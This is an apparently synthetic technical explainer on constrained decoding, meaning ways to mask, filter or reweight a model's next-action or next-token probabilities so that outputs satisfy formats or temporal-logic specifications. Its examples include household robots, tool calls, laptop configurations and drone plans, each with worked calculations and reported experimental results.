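# Constrained decoding as a way to generate desired actions from sequence-model policies

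## Policies that produce actions in sequence, and ways to impose a requirement on them

Constrained decoding is a family of techniques for controlling what a generative model outputs. The model assigns a probability to each thing it could produce next, and a separate procedure picks one. The constraint acts on that procedure and leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged. The technique comes from language models, where programmers use it to guarantee that an answer is valid JSON or that generated code parses. Some robots now run on models of much the same design that produce movements instead of words, and *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to robots that navigate houses.

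Many of the rules that engineers impose in this way are prohibitions, such as staying out of the bedroom or never leaving a permitted zone. A rule can also require something to happen. For example, a robot told only to find an alarm clock may be low on battery, and its operator may need it to reach a charger within 60 time steps. The operator could retrain the model on examples of docking, but retraining takes a lot of computation, and because these models choose partly at random, training alone can hardly guarantee strict compliance. Constraining the model's choice of actions directly avoids both problems, if it works. Whether it can work for requirements as well as prohibitions depends on how the models produce actions and how the operator writes the rule.

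### From an observation to a movement

A policy is a model that maps observations and instructions to actions. SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe, three policies for household navigation, are convenient examples because their outputs are simple. Each contains a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which reads camera images, the instruction ("find an alarm clock") and the history so far. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) lists the navigation moves the three share: going 0.2 metres forward or back, and turning 30 or 6 degrees to either side. Another action ends the task.

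For every action on the list the transformer computes one number, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

For example, a robot might have three possible actions, stepping forward, left or right, with logits of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 3.67 and 1.22. Dividing each by their sum, 12.28, gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Any action with a finite logit has a probability above zero.

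Decoding turns these probabilities into a choice of action. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable action. Sampling draws an action at random according to these probabilities, so this robot steps forward in six cases out of ten. Beam search extends several sequences in parallel and keeps the most probable. Once the robot has executed the action, the camera delivers a new image, the action joins the history, and the transformer computes new logits. Each choice therefore depends on the earlier ones, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A policy that works this way, or that generates a short stretch of actions at a time, is a sequence-model policy. The idea goes back to 2021. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer to generate actions that fit a desired total reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning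 as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) split states, actions and rewards into tokens and used beam search as a planner.

Robot arms need finer control than a menu of seven moves allows, so vision-language-action models, which are large policies built from pretrained image-and-text models, represent an arm's motion in one of two ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes both. In the discrete approach, a tokenizer divides the range of each commanded quantity into bins (256 in the early models RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA), and the transformer predicts bin numbers one after another as if they were words. The models usually predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the robot executes wholly or in part before the policy receives a new observation. With simple binning, a ten-step chunk for an arm with seven commanded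 quantities needs 70 tokens.

The choice of tokens affects how easily the output can be constrained. In the navigation policies, each token is a complete move whose consequence a program can predict. In a binned arm policy, a token is only one coordinate of one step, and a program can't predict where the hand will go until the policy has generated the other six. More compact tokenizers make the link between a token and a movement even less direct. FAST, for instance, describes each quantity over the whole chunk by its frequency components and then compresses the result, so a token no longer belongs to any particular step. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the tokenizer determines both the finest motion the policy can express and how much computation it takes to decode a chunk.

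Continuous policies generate actions by denoising instead of predicting tokens. They start from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and refine it over a few steps into a smooth, real-valued motion. Current generalist models mostly work this way, according to *Physical AI*, and *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes the same shift from early token-based models to denoising ones. Some recent systems combine the two approaches by training the large backbone on action tokens and using a small denoising module to produce the motion at run time. Constraints are harder to apply to denoising because the generator never produces a list of options with a probability for each. The definitions that follow are easiest to state for discrete actions, and applying them to continuous motion requires additional techniques.

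### Writing the requirement down

A program can enforce only what it can check, so a requirement like "stay out of the bedroom" has to be written as a specification, a precise statement of what the behaviour must satisfy. Specifications can be written in a temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the older of the two logics commonly used here, describes conditions that are true or false at each moment. Its operators are X (at the next moment), G (always, from "globally"), F (eventually, from "finally") and U (until). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example G(r or X g). If r means "the door is shut" and g means "the alarm sounds", this formula requires that, at every moment of the run, the door is shut or the alarm sounds one moment later. LTL can specify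 the order of events, but it has no direct way to express a deadline in seconds or a distance in metres.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, supplies both. Its basic conditions are inequalities over measured quantities, such as "the distance to the charger is below 0.5 metres", and its operators carry a time window. The two rules for the household robot become:

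- G(0,160) not bedroom: at every step from 0 to 160, the robot is outside the bedroom. This is an avoidance requirement.
- F(0,60) charger: at some step from 0 to 60, the robot is at the charger. This is an achievement requirement.

The until operator requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. In one of Yüksel and Aksaray's test cases, (not charger) U(0,150) stove means that the robot must check the stove within 150 steps and stay away from the charger until it does. Operators can also be nested. F(0,150) G(0,10) charger means that the robot must be docked at some point within the first 150 steps and stay docked for ten more, so a checker may need to follow the robot for 160 steps to tell whether the requirement is met.

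STL also defines a number, the robustness, that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For an inequality, the robustness at one moment is the margin by which the inequality holds or fails. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over the time window, because the condition must hold at every moment, while "eventually" takes the maximum, because the condition only has to hold once. For example, consider a short run in which the robot counts as docked when it is less than 0.5 metres from the charger, and its distance from the bedroom counts as positive while it is outside the room.

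| Step | Distance to charger (m) | Docking margin: 0.5 minus distance | Distance to bedroom (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Over these five steps, "always outside the bedroom" has robustness 0.3, the minimum of the last column. "Eventually docked" has robustness 0.2, the maximum of the docking margins. The requirement that both hold has robustness 0.2, the smaller of the two values.

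If the run stops after step 2, the robustness of the avoidance requirement is still 0.3, but that of the achievement requirement is −0.1, although the robot is doing what it should. Robustness for avoidance is a minimum over the trajectory, so it can only fall as the trajectory grows longer, and a run that begins in compliance may later break the requirement. Robustness for achievement is a maximum, which can only rise, so a run usually begins in breach of the requirement and may later meet it. A checker that vetoed every action after which the robustness was negative would work tolerably for avoiding the bedroom, but for reaching the charger it would veto every action at step 0, including the step towards the charger.

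Under the definition that Alshiekh and colleagues use, a specification is a safety specification if every run that violates it has an initial stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. For a rule against entering the bedroom, that stretch ends when the robot enters. A requirement with a deadline also qualifies, since a robot that has not docked by step 60 has failed for good. Detecting the failure at step 60 is too late to prevent it. The failure became unavoidable earlier, when the remaining distance first exceeded what the robot could cover in the remaining time, and only a prediction would have revealed it.

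When a rule involves order, what a robot may do depends on what it has already done as well as where it is. For example, a robot beside the charger may dock only if it has already checked the stove. An automaton tracks this history using a finite set of states and rules for moving between them as events occur. Four states are enough for the stove rule: stove not yet checked, stove checked, docked in the right order, and failed. Checking the stove moves the automaton from the first state to the second. Docking then moves it to the third, but docking before the check moves it to the fourth, which it never leaves. Deadlines also require a step counter. Known procedures translate any LTL safety formula into an automaton of this kind, which accepts a run only if the run stays within a set of safe states. Yüksel and Aksaray do something similar for STL by combining the robot's physical state with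 a record of which parts of the formula it has already satisfied.

### Applying it to the choice of an action

In the earlier example, the robot's policy assigned probabilities of 0.6 to forward, 0.3 to left and 0.1 to right. Suppose a dynamics model, which predicts the next physical state from the current state and an action, shows that a step forward would take the robot into the bedroom. There are several ways to use this information.

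Filtering checks each action after the policy has chosen it. If the action fails, the filter blocks it or replaces it, commonly with a fixed fallback that cannot immediately break the rule, such as turning on the spot. In the example, the robot then steps left with probability 0.3, steps right with probability 0.1 and turns on the spot with probability 0.6. The rule holds, but in most cases the robot now does something the policy did not propose, and if the next image looks much like the last one, the policy may propose the same forbidden step again. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a safe fallback may serve the task poorly, and that a filter intervening only at the last moment can make the system oscillate along the edge of the safe region.

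Masking changes the probabilities before an action is chosen. The decoder sets the logit of each disallowed action to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero, and the softmax spreads the probability over the remaining actions. With the forward step disallowed, left and right keep their logits of 1.3 and 0.2, whose exponentials are 3.67 and 1.22, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Left remains three times as likely as right. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that, of all distributions that exclude the disallowed actions, the masked one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. This divergence is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Here the ratio is 2.5 for both remaining actions, so the divergence is ln 2.5, about 0.92. Always stepping left would also avoid the forward step, but with a divergence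 of ln(1/0.3), about 1.20, and always stepping right would give 2.30.

Reweighting raises or lowers probabilities according to how well each action serves the specification, without excluding any action. A decoder might multiply each probability by a positive weight that grows with the predicted robustness and then rescale. If forward receives one sixth of the weight of the other two, the products are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The robot still enters the bedroom one time in five, but an action remains available even if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that it will violate the specification.

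Exact conditioning looks at whole sequences. It takes the base policy, meaning the pretrained policy as it behaves with no constraint, discards every sequence of actions that violates the specification, and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others:

Q(sequence) = π(sequence) / Z if the sequence satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the base policy's probability and Z is the total probability of all satisfying sequences. Kapoor and colleagues take this distribution as the ideal that a constrained decoder should approach, because every sample obeys the rule and the policy's own preferences, in the sense of its relative probabilities, survive intact.

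Exact conditioning and masking give the same result for a single action but can differ widely over several steps. To sample from Q one action at a time, a decoder has to multiply each action's probability by the future-satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the base policy would satisfy the specification if it continued from that point. If the rule covers the next twenty steps, the base policy might stay out of the bedroom only one time in ten after a step to the left, which leads into a corridor, and nine times in ten after a step to the right. The products are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for left and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for right. Exact conditioning therefore gives left 0.25 and right 0.75, the reverse of the mask. A mask that checks only the next state misses this difference because neither step breaks the rule by itself. Exact conditioning is difficult because the decoder isn't given the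 figures 0.1 and 0.9.

### What separates filtering from generation

A filter checks an action after the policy chooses it and a mask checks before, but both can produce the same distribution. Suppose a filter has no fallback and, after rejecting an action, redraws from the same probabilities until it gets an allowed one. If each draw is rejected with probability 0.6, the robot steps left on the first draw with probability 0.3, on the second with probability 0.6 × 0.3, on the third with 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, and so on. The sum is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the filter's distribution is exactly the same as the mask's. The filter needs two and a half draws on average.

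The same equivalence appears in older work on shields, which are programs that stand between a learning agent and its environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and another that corrects the action afterwards. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) constructs the second kind from the first. The resulting shield keeps the agent's action if it is on the list and otherwise picks one that is. The two shields permit the same actions and differ only when the agent's own choice would be unsafe, in which case the first lets the agent select a substitute and the second selects one itself. Masking and redrawing use the policy's probabilities to select the substitute, while a fixed fallback ignores them.

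Kapoor and colleagues also object that correcting actions afterwards breaks the chain in which each action depends on the last. How much this matters depends on the policy. A policy that observes again after every move and receives the executed action as part of its history can adjust at the next step. But if a policy generates a chunk of ten actions, with steps two to ten assuming that step one was forward, and a filter then replaces step one, the other nine actions are for a position the robot never reached. A filter could avoid this by rejecting the whole chunk and drawing a new one.

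A filter can account for consequences well beyond the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 39 metres from the edge, a crash is already certain, but a check that predicts only the next second would miss this because the car will still be on solid ground. To avoid this problem, they use the specification and a coarse model of the surroundings to compute in advance the set of situations from which some strategy stays safe whatever the environment does. The shield then forbids any action that leaves this set. They compute the set by solving a game between the system and its environment, which the car loses once it is too close to the edge to stop.

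To enforce a prohibition, then, a decoder needs a sound list of permitted actions and a sensible rule for choosing among them. Whether a constraint can also make a policy do something remains an open question. The 2021 models of Chen and colleagues and Janner and colleagues could generate actions aimed at a chosen outcome, but their training sequences included the desired reward or final state. A decoding constraint has to make a policy meet a requirement that may never have appeared in its training.

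Masking out actions that would make a requirement impossible to meet can force a policy to satisfy it. Suppose a robot is twenty moves from its charger, counting turns, with twenty steps left and only one shortest route. Every action off that route would make it miss the deadline, so a mask that looks far enough ahead removes them all, and the robot drives to the charger whatever its instruction was. With 60 steps left, the same mask removes almost nothing at first, and the policy continues its instructed task, such as searching for an alarm clock. In between, several ways of meeting the deadline remain, and the policy's probabilities decide among them. Those probabilities may be a poor guide. If the policy rated two surviving actions at 0.002 and 0.001, rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, which hides how unlikely the policy considered both. When only one action is left, the mask determines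 the move and the policy contributes nothing to it. It is therefore easier to make the robot dock than to establish how much of its behaviour still draws on what the policy learned.

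## Requirements that can be checked on the text itself: formats, tool calls and robot plans

A program can check some requirements from the text alone, such as whether a sentence contains a given word or a tool call has the right arguments. It doesn't have to predict anything about the physical world, so text is a good place to test whether a constraint can make a model do something. Some early methods for constraining neural text generators imposed this kind of constraint by forcing the model to use particular words.

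### Forcing words into a text

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, wanted translation systems to accept corrections and specialist terms from their users. Ordinary beam search keeps only the most probable partial sentences, so if the user requires a word that the model considers improbable, the search soon drops every partial sentence containing it. Grid beam search avoids this by keeping a separate list for each number of required tokens that a partial sentence can contain. At each step, the decoder can add one of the model's most probable tokens, which keeps the sentence in the same list, or the next token of a required phrase, which moves it to the next list. Only sentences in the last list, which contain every required token, can count as finished.

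The lists guarantee that the required words appear, and the model's probabilities determine where they go and what surrounds them. Hokamp and Liu tested this by simulating a person correcting a translation. In each round they picked up to three words that were in the reference translation but missing from the output, and required them in the next attempt. After three rounds, the English–German score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference, had risen from 18.44 to 43.92. Some of that gain is automatic, since the required words came from the same reference that BLEU uses. A fairer test used a glossary of software terms extracted automatically from separate training documents. Requiring the glossary's translations raised the score by about 2 points for German and French and by almost 14 for Portuguese.

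Sorting partial sentences by the number of required words they contain favours those that use the easy words first, a bias that Papay and Klinger (2026) examined in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. Suppose a sentence must contain both "dog" and "frisbee", and the model's average probability is 1 in 1,000 for "dog" and 1 in 100,000 for "frisbee". A partial sentence that already contains "dog" has a probability of 1 in a million, while one that contains "frisbee" has a probability of 2 in 100 million. Both are ranked in the same list, where the "dog" sentence scores 50 times higher although it still needs the harder word. Papay and Klinger's correction amounts to multiplying each probability by the average probabilities of the missing words. This gives 1 in 100 billion for the "dog" sentence and 2 in 100 billion for the "frisbee" sentence, which reverses their order. In their experiments,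 the correction removed the bias and also led to more probable sentences. Keeping a separate list for every combination of required words would also remove the bias, but ten words would then need up to 1,024 lists instead of eleven.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) accepts constraints written as logical formulas over words, such as "(dog or dogs) and (throw or throws) and not cat". The decoder records whether each part of the formula currently holds and whether this can still change. A missing "dog" can be added later in the sentence, but a "cat" already in the text is a permanent violation. Similarly, a robot that hasn't reached its charger may still do so, but one that has entered a forbidden bedroom has already broken the rule. NeuroLogic discards a candidate outright only when the violation is permanent. It groups the remaining candidates by which parts of the formula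 they have satisfied for good, and takes the best from each group in turn, so that sentences that start with the hard words can stay in the search.

One test of NeuroLogic used CommonGen, a benchmark that supplies a few everyday concepts (dog, frisbee, catch, throw) and asks for a sentence using all of them. GPT-2 with no task-specific training covered 8.3 percent of the concepts with ordinary beam search and 96.0 percent with NeuroLogic. Its score on a version of BLEU rose from 1.5 to 23.5, close to the 24.7 that a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached with ordinary beam search. The constraint largely replaced fine-tuning on this task, although the formula supplied the words that the task asks for. Coverage fell short of 100 percent because NeuroLogic penalizes violations of the formula within an approximate search.

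### Masking with an automaton

Many applications need the whole output to follow a format. For example, a language model that controls a thermostat has to produce a tool call, which is a line of text that other software can execute, such as set_temperature(21). Suppose the thermostat accepts whole degrees Celsius from 16 to 25. An automaton can describe all the permitted calls, and the decoder then repeats four operations:

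1. Look up which tokens the automaton permits in its current state.
2. Mask all the other tokens.
3. Sample a token.
4. Move the automaton to the state to which this token leads.

If each digit is one token, the last part of the call goes as follows.

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| set_temperature( | 1, 2 |
| set_temperature(1 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| set_temperature(2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
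| set_temperature(22 | closing bracket |
| set_temperature(22) | end of output |

If the user asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, the model may give the digit 7 the highest probability after the opening bracket. The mask removes the 7. A mask that checked only whether the next token was a digit would allow it, and the decoder could then no longer produce a permitted temperature.

A mask has to admit a token only if the text could still grow into a complete valid output. A program can work this out in advance by tracing the automaton's transitions backwards from its accepting states, where a valid output may end. It then forbids transitions to any state the search didn't reach. In every remaining state, the decoder can end the output or add a permitted token, so it never gets stuck. The mask permits the end-of-output token only in accepting states, so the model can't choose to stop before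 the call is complete. A requirement that something appear in the text therefore becomes a restriction on when the output may end. The mask doesn't force the output to end, however. If a tool accepts a free-text message as an argument, the message may continue until it reaches the length limit, leaving the call incomplete.

Formats with nesting, such as JSON objects inside other objects, need more than a finite automaton because the decoder has to track any number of open brackets. Engines such as XGrammar use a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building structures out of smaller ones, and keep the open brackets on a stack, but the four operations stay the same.

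A fixed grammar usually accepts any well-formed name, including names of things that don't exist. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that when the grammar left column names open, all 90 database queries in a set referred to a column that the database lacked. Their decoder builds the list of permitted names during generation, using the database, a command-line tool's description of its own options, or the variables that the program has declared so far. On a test with SQL, the standard database language, the share of queries that returned the expected results rose from 76 to 100 percent. The extra work slowed generation by between 10.6 and 17.8 percent compared with XGrammar.

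### Rules that link one value to another

An output can have a permitted value in every field and still break a rule that connects the fields. Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, use the example of a laptop configuration with three rules. A dedicated graphics chip needs an extended battery, an i7 or i9 processor needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and 16 gigabytes or more also needs an extended battery. Before the model fills in a field, a logic solver takes the rules together with all the choices made so far, which the researchers call the residual specification. For each possible value, the solver determines whether any complete configuration containing it would satisfy this specification. The decoder then builds a small grammar that accepts only the values for which one exists. For a request for a gaming laptop, the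 run went like this:

| Field | Values still possible | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i7 |
| Memory (GB) | 16, 32 | 16 |
| Graphics | integrated, dedicated | dedicated |
| Disk (GB) | 256, 512, 1024 | 1024 |
| Battery | extended | extended |

The method works like the thermostat mask, but with a solver in place of a precomputed automaton. When only one value is possible, as with the battery, the program fills it in without calling the model. Previti and colleagues tested the method on 89 problems in product configuration, scheduling, routing and similar areas, some with several thousand variables. The solver took a median of 1.1 percent of the running time, and in the median problem about half the variables had only one possible value left when the program reached them. Generating values with the model and rejecting the invalid ones took many more model calls and was slower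 on most problems.

A configuration can satisfy every rule and still contradict the user's request. If the user asks for a standard battery but the model has already chosen an i7, the rules require at least 16 gigabytes of memory and therefore an extended battery. A second version of the method prompts the model, before each choice, to judge whether any of the remaining values suits the request. If the answer is no, the program excludes those values and goes back to revise earlier choices. In this example, excluding the extended battery leaves only configurations with an i5, 8 gigabytes of memory and integrated graphics.

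Previti and colleagues compared the two versions on 98 requests. The output contained a value that clashed with the request in 92 cases without backtracking and 13 with it. They had selected these requests because a conflict arose in both versions, so the figures don't measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, generated and judged the outputs, but using GPT-5.5 as the judge gave similar counts of 90 and 14. Backtracking is possible here because a half-finished configuration can be revised freely. A robot can revise a plan this way only before carrying it out.

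### Text that does not grow from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In each round, the model gives a separate probability distribution for every blank, and the decoder draws a token for each, keeps some of the draws and blanks out the rest. Masking each position separately can therefore still produce invalid text, as *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows with a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask must allow a decimal point in either position, but drawing one in both gives "..", which is not a number.

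Their solution is to work out the probabilities of whole strings under the constraint. Suppose the model gives the first position a 0.4 chance of being "1" and a 0.6 chance of being a point, and the second position 0.3 and 0.7. Because the model treats the positions as independent within a round, the probability of a string is the product of its parts:

| String | Probability | Valid? | Probability under the constraint |
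|---|---|---|---|
| .. | 0.42 | no | 0 |
| 1. | 0.28 | yes | 0.48 |
| .1 | 0.18 | yes | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.12 | yes | 0.21 |

The decoder runs backwards through the automaton and computes, for each state at each position, the total probability of all valid completions, so it doesn't need to list every string. In the example, a point in the first position leaves a valid completion with probability 0.3, and a "1" leaves one with probability 1. Exact conditioning requires these future-satisfaction probabilities, which a left-to-right decoder normally lacks. They are easy to compute here because positions are independent within a round. The method is exact only for that round, since later rounds change the model's predictions, and Dang and Ermon describe exact sampling over the whole process as intractable.

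They tested it on two diffusion models. The results below are percentages for Dream-7B when it always takes the most probable option. With the constraint, every output was valid.

| Task | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, JSON format | 86.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Tool calls, Python format | 36.0 | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 38.0 | 36.4 | 92.4 |
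| Countdown (reach a target number) | 53.6 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Database queries | 72.2 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 80.2 | 39.9 | 40.2 |

The tool calls come from the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. On the JSON version, random sampling got 22.3 percent correct without the constraint and 69.0 percent with it. The model could evidently pick the right function and arguments in many cases where it failed to format them correctly.

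The results in the other rows depend on how much of the task the constraint covers. For Countdown, the automaton accepts only correct calculations that end at the target, so the score of 100 percent follows from the set-up. For Sudoku, the constraint covers the layout and the given numbers but not the rules about rows, columns and boxes. The model still had to solve the puzzle, and it did so far more often when it could not break the layout or change the given numbers. For database queries and word problems, validity rose by about 28 and 20 percentage points respectively, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on each.

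The backward pass through the automaton normally takes one step per token, which more than doubled the running time in a test on 200 tool-call examples. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4 percent by repeatedly splitting the text in half and processing the halves in parallel.

### Robot plans in words

A robot's plan is also text when a language model writes it as a list of actions such as "go to the orange room". In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues apply an automaton to such plans for drones and robot arms. A typical command for a drone is to visit a set of rooms while following rules about the order, such as not visiting the black room before the orange one. A language model first translates the command into linear temporal logic. Since the translation may be wrong, the system paraphrases the command 20 times, samples 10 formulas for each paraphrase, groups logically equivalent formulas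 and chooses one from the largest group. A program then converts this formula into an automaton.

The planning model, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, generates the plan one action at a time. If an action would take the automaton to a state with no path to acceptance, the decoder sets that action's probability to zero and draws again. In one example, the model assigns landmark A a probability of 0.75, but the drone must not visit A before B, so the decoder removes A and draws B instead.

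In simulation with constrained decoding, 95.2 percent of the drone plans and 93.6 percent of the plans for a robot arm sorting blocks satisfied the whole command, compared with 80.8 and 69.6 percent without it. GPT-4, with the command and three example plans in its prompt, reached 37.6 and 30.8 percent. The translation into logic was correct for 98.0 percent of the drone commands and 95.2 percent of the block-sorting ones. Translation errors probably account for some of the remaining failures, because the decoder enforces the formula even when it is wrong.

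These commands contain requirements as well as prohibitions, since the drone has to visit every room on its list. The automaton rules out any action that would make this impossible, but it doesn't force the plan to progress. The formulas set no deadline for the whole tour, so a plan could keep returning to permitted rooms without finishing. This may be partly why fine-tuning the planner on efficient plans mattered so much. The constrained planner completed the drone tasks in 84.6 percent of cases without fine-tuning and 100 percent with it.

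Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, place the automaton outside the language model. Their system also translates rules into temporal logic, but an expert checks the formulas. GPT-4 then proposes an action, and the automaton checks it. If the action breaks a rule, the system discards it, prompts GPT-4 to explain the violation, and adds the explanation to the prompt before GPT-4 tries again. One such explanation is that the user must enter the living room before the bathroom. Yang and colleagues argue that the explanation shifts the model's probabilities towards permitted actions. If the system only discarded the action, they argue, the other probabilities would stay the same and the model would probably propose something similar next. The method also works with models whose probabilities aren't available. Some of the rules require an action, such as closing the fridge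 after opening it. To enforce these, the system lets the plan end only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

In a household simulator, the robot never broke a rule when experts had checked the formulas, and it completed 98 percent of its tasks. With unchecked formulas, it avoided violations in 84 percent of runs on tasks about the order of rooms and in 94 percent on tasks involving household objects. When GPT-4 received the rules only in its prompt, the robot avoided violations in 56 percent of runs on both kinds of task. Yang and colleagues also ran two tasks on a Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules each. The robot broke no rules with the checked automaton, but with the rules only in the prompt it avoided violations in 34 percent of runs. It finished its task equally often under both systems. When the rules contradicted the task, the automaton-based system stopped, while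 the other agents carried on and broke the rules.

Wu and colleagues ran the safety chip on their own tasks and recorded success rates of 84.4 percent for the drone and 73.2 percent for the arm. Planning took 28 and 52 seconds, compared with 6 and 8 for SELP. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking versus re-prompting, because SELP's planner had been trained on these kinds of tasks. With an untrained planner, SELP scored 77.8 percent on the drone tasks, below the safety chip, and 81.4 percent on the arm tasks, above it. The two groups also define success differently. Yang and colleagues count a robot as safe if it stops halfway without breaking a rule, while Wu and colleagues count only plans that satisfy the full command.

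### Formats and the quality of reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps first, and a format that starts with the answer leaves no room for these steps. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats lowered the accuracy of then-current models on reasoning tasks. A mask can also hurt the output by forcing a token that the model considers unlikely. If the model would probably begin with an explanation but the format requires an opening brace, the decoder has to output the brace, and every later token is conditioned on it.

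*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of masking as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and original distributions. For a single token, this is the logarithm of one over the total probability of the permitted tokens. If that probability is 0.05, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0, and if it is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.1. The divergences add up over the output, and the mask still doesn't account for what later steps will require, as in the corridor example.

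Letting the model reason before the constraint applies may help with both difficulties. In CRANE, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) combined unconstrained reasoning with grammar-constrained output. Reddy and colleagues have the model write a complete free draft, then generate the structured answer with that draft in context. The draft makes tokens that fit the format more probable, so the mask has less to change. For a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both correct and in the right format rose from 15.2 percent with ordinary constrained decoding to 39.0 percent with the draft. This comparison measures the benefit of the draft rather than the harm done by the format.

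Dang and Ermon's results on word problems support the same conclusion. They constrained only the mathematical expressions between special markers. Accuracy went from 39.9 to 40.2 percent for Dream-7B and from 49.6 to 49.2 percent for LLaDA-8B, the other model they tested. Constraining only the parts that other software must read therefore barely changed accuracy. The 2024 objection applies mainly to formats that replace the reasoning, and much less to those that follow it or leave it alone.

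### Valid outputs that are wrong

The thermostat accepts any call from set_temperature(16) to set_temperature(25), but only 22 is close to the 72 degrees Fahrenheit that the user asked for. A tighter specification could include the conversion, and the mask would then enforce the right answer, much as the Countdown automaton did. But whoever writes that specification has already done the part of the task that the model might get wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the names in a program exist, and leave the choice of algorithm and the intention behind a query to the model.

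A robot can also fail to carry out a plan that satisfies every constraint. The automaton marks the orange room as visited when the decoder writes "go to the orange room", whether or not the drone arrives. Yang and colleagues assume that the system always has correct information about which conditions hold and how each action changes them, and in their tests on the Spot they also assumed that nothing mechanical would fail. Checking is even harder for a policy that controls a robot directly, because its outputs don't name rooms. Whether a 20-centimetre step forward breaks a rule about the bedroom depends on the robot's position and heading.

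## Requirements on the physical world: masking and reweighting a robot's next action

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues point out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) that adding a token to a text completely determines the new text, whereas a robot's next state depends on its surroundings as well as its action. A decoder for robots therefore has to predict where each action would lead before it can exclude any.

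SafeDec works this way. Kapoor and colleagues first published it as *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) and presented it at ICML in 2026. Besides the rule itself, the method needs the policy's logits, a dynamics model and an accurate estimate of where the robot is. For some rules, the decoder would also need other data, such as what the robot is holding. Parv Kapoor's blog post *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* gives the example of staying out of the bedroom while carrying food.

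### Predicting where each move leads

SafeDec uses the unicycle model, which describes a robot by its position (x, y) and its heading θ. The robot can turn on the spot and drive along the line it faces, but it can't slide sideways. For the navigation moves of the household policies, the model consists of two rules:

- A forward step takes the robot to (x + 0.2 cos θ, y + 0.2 sin θ), in metres, and a backward step subtracts the same amounts.
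- A turn changes θ by 30 or 6 degrees and leaves the position unchanged.

Suppose the bedroom begins at x = 2.00 and the robot stands at x = 1.85, facing the bedroom directly.

| Move | Predicted x (m) | Distance outside the bedroom (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.05 | −0.05 |
| Back | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Any turn | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Forward, after one 30-degree turn | 2.02 | −0.02 |
| Forward, after two 30-degree turns the same way | 1.95 | 0.05 |

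The first three rows are the robot's current choices, and the decoder excludes the forward step. If the robot turns 30 degrees, the forward step is still forbidden. After a second turn in the same direction, the forward step is allowed again, and the robot can drive on at an angle to the boundary.

The decoder checks only one step ahead. That wasn't enough for the car approaching a cliff, because its momentum could carry it over the edge. The unicycle robot has no momentum, and turning doesn't change its position, so under a rule about forbidden places, a robot in a permitted place always has at least four permitted moves.

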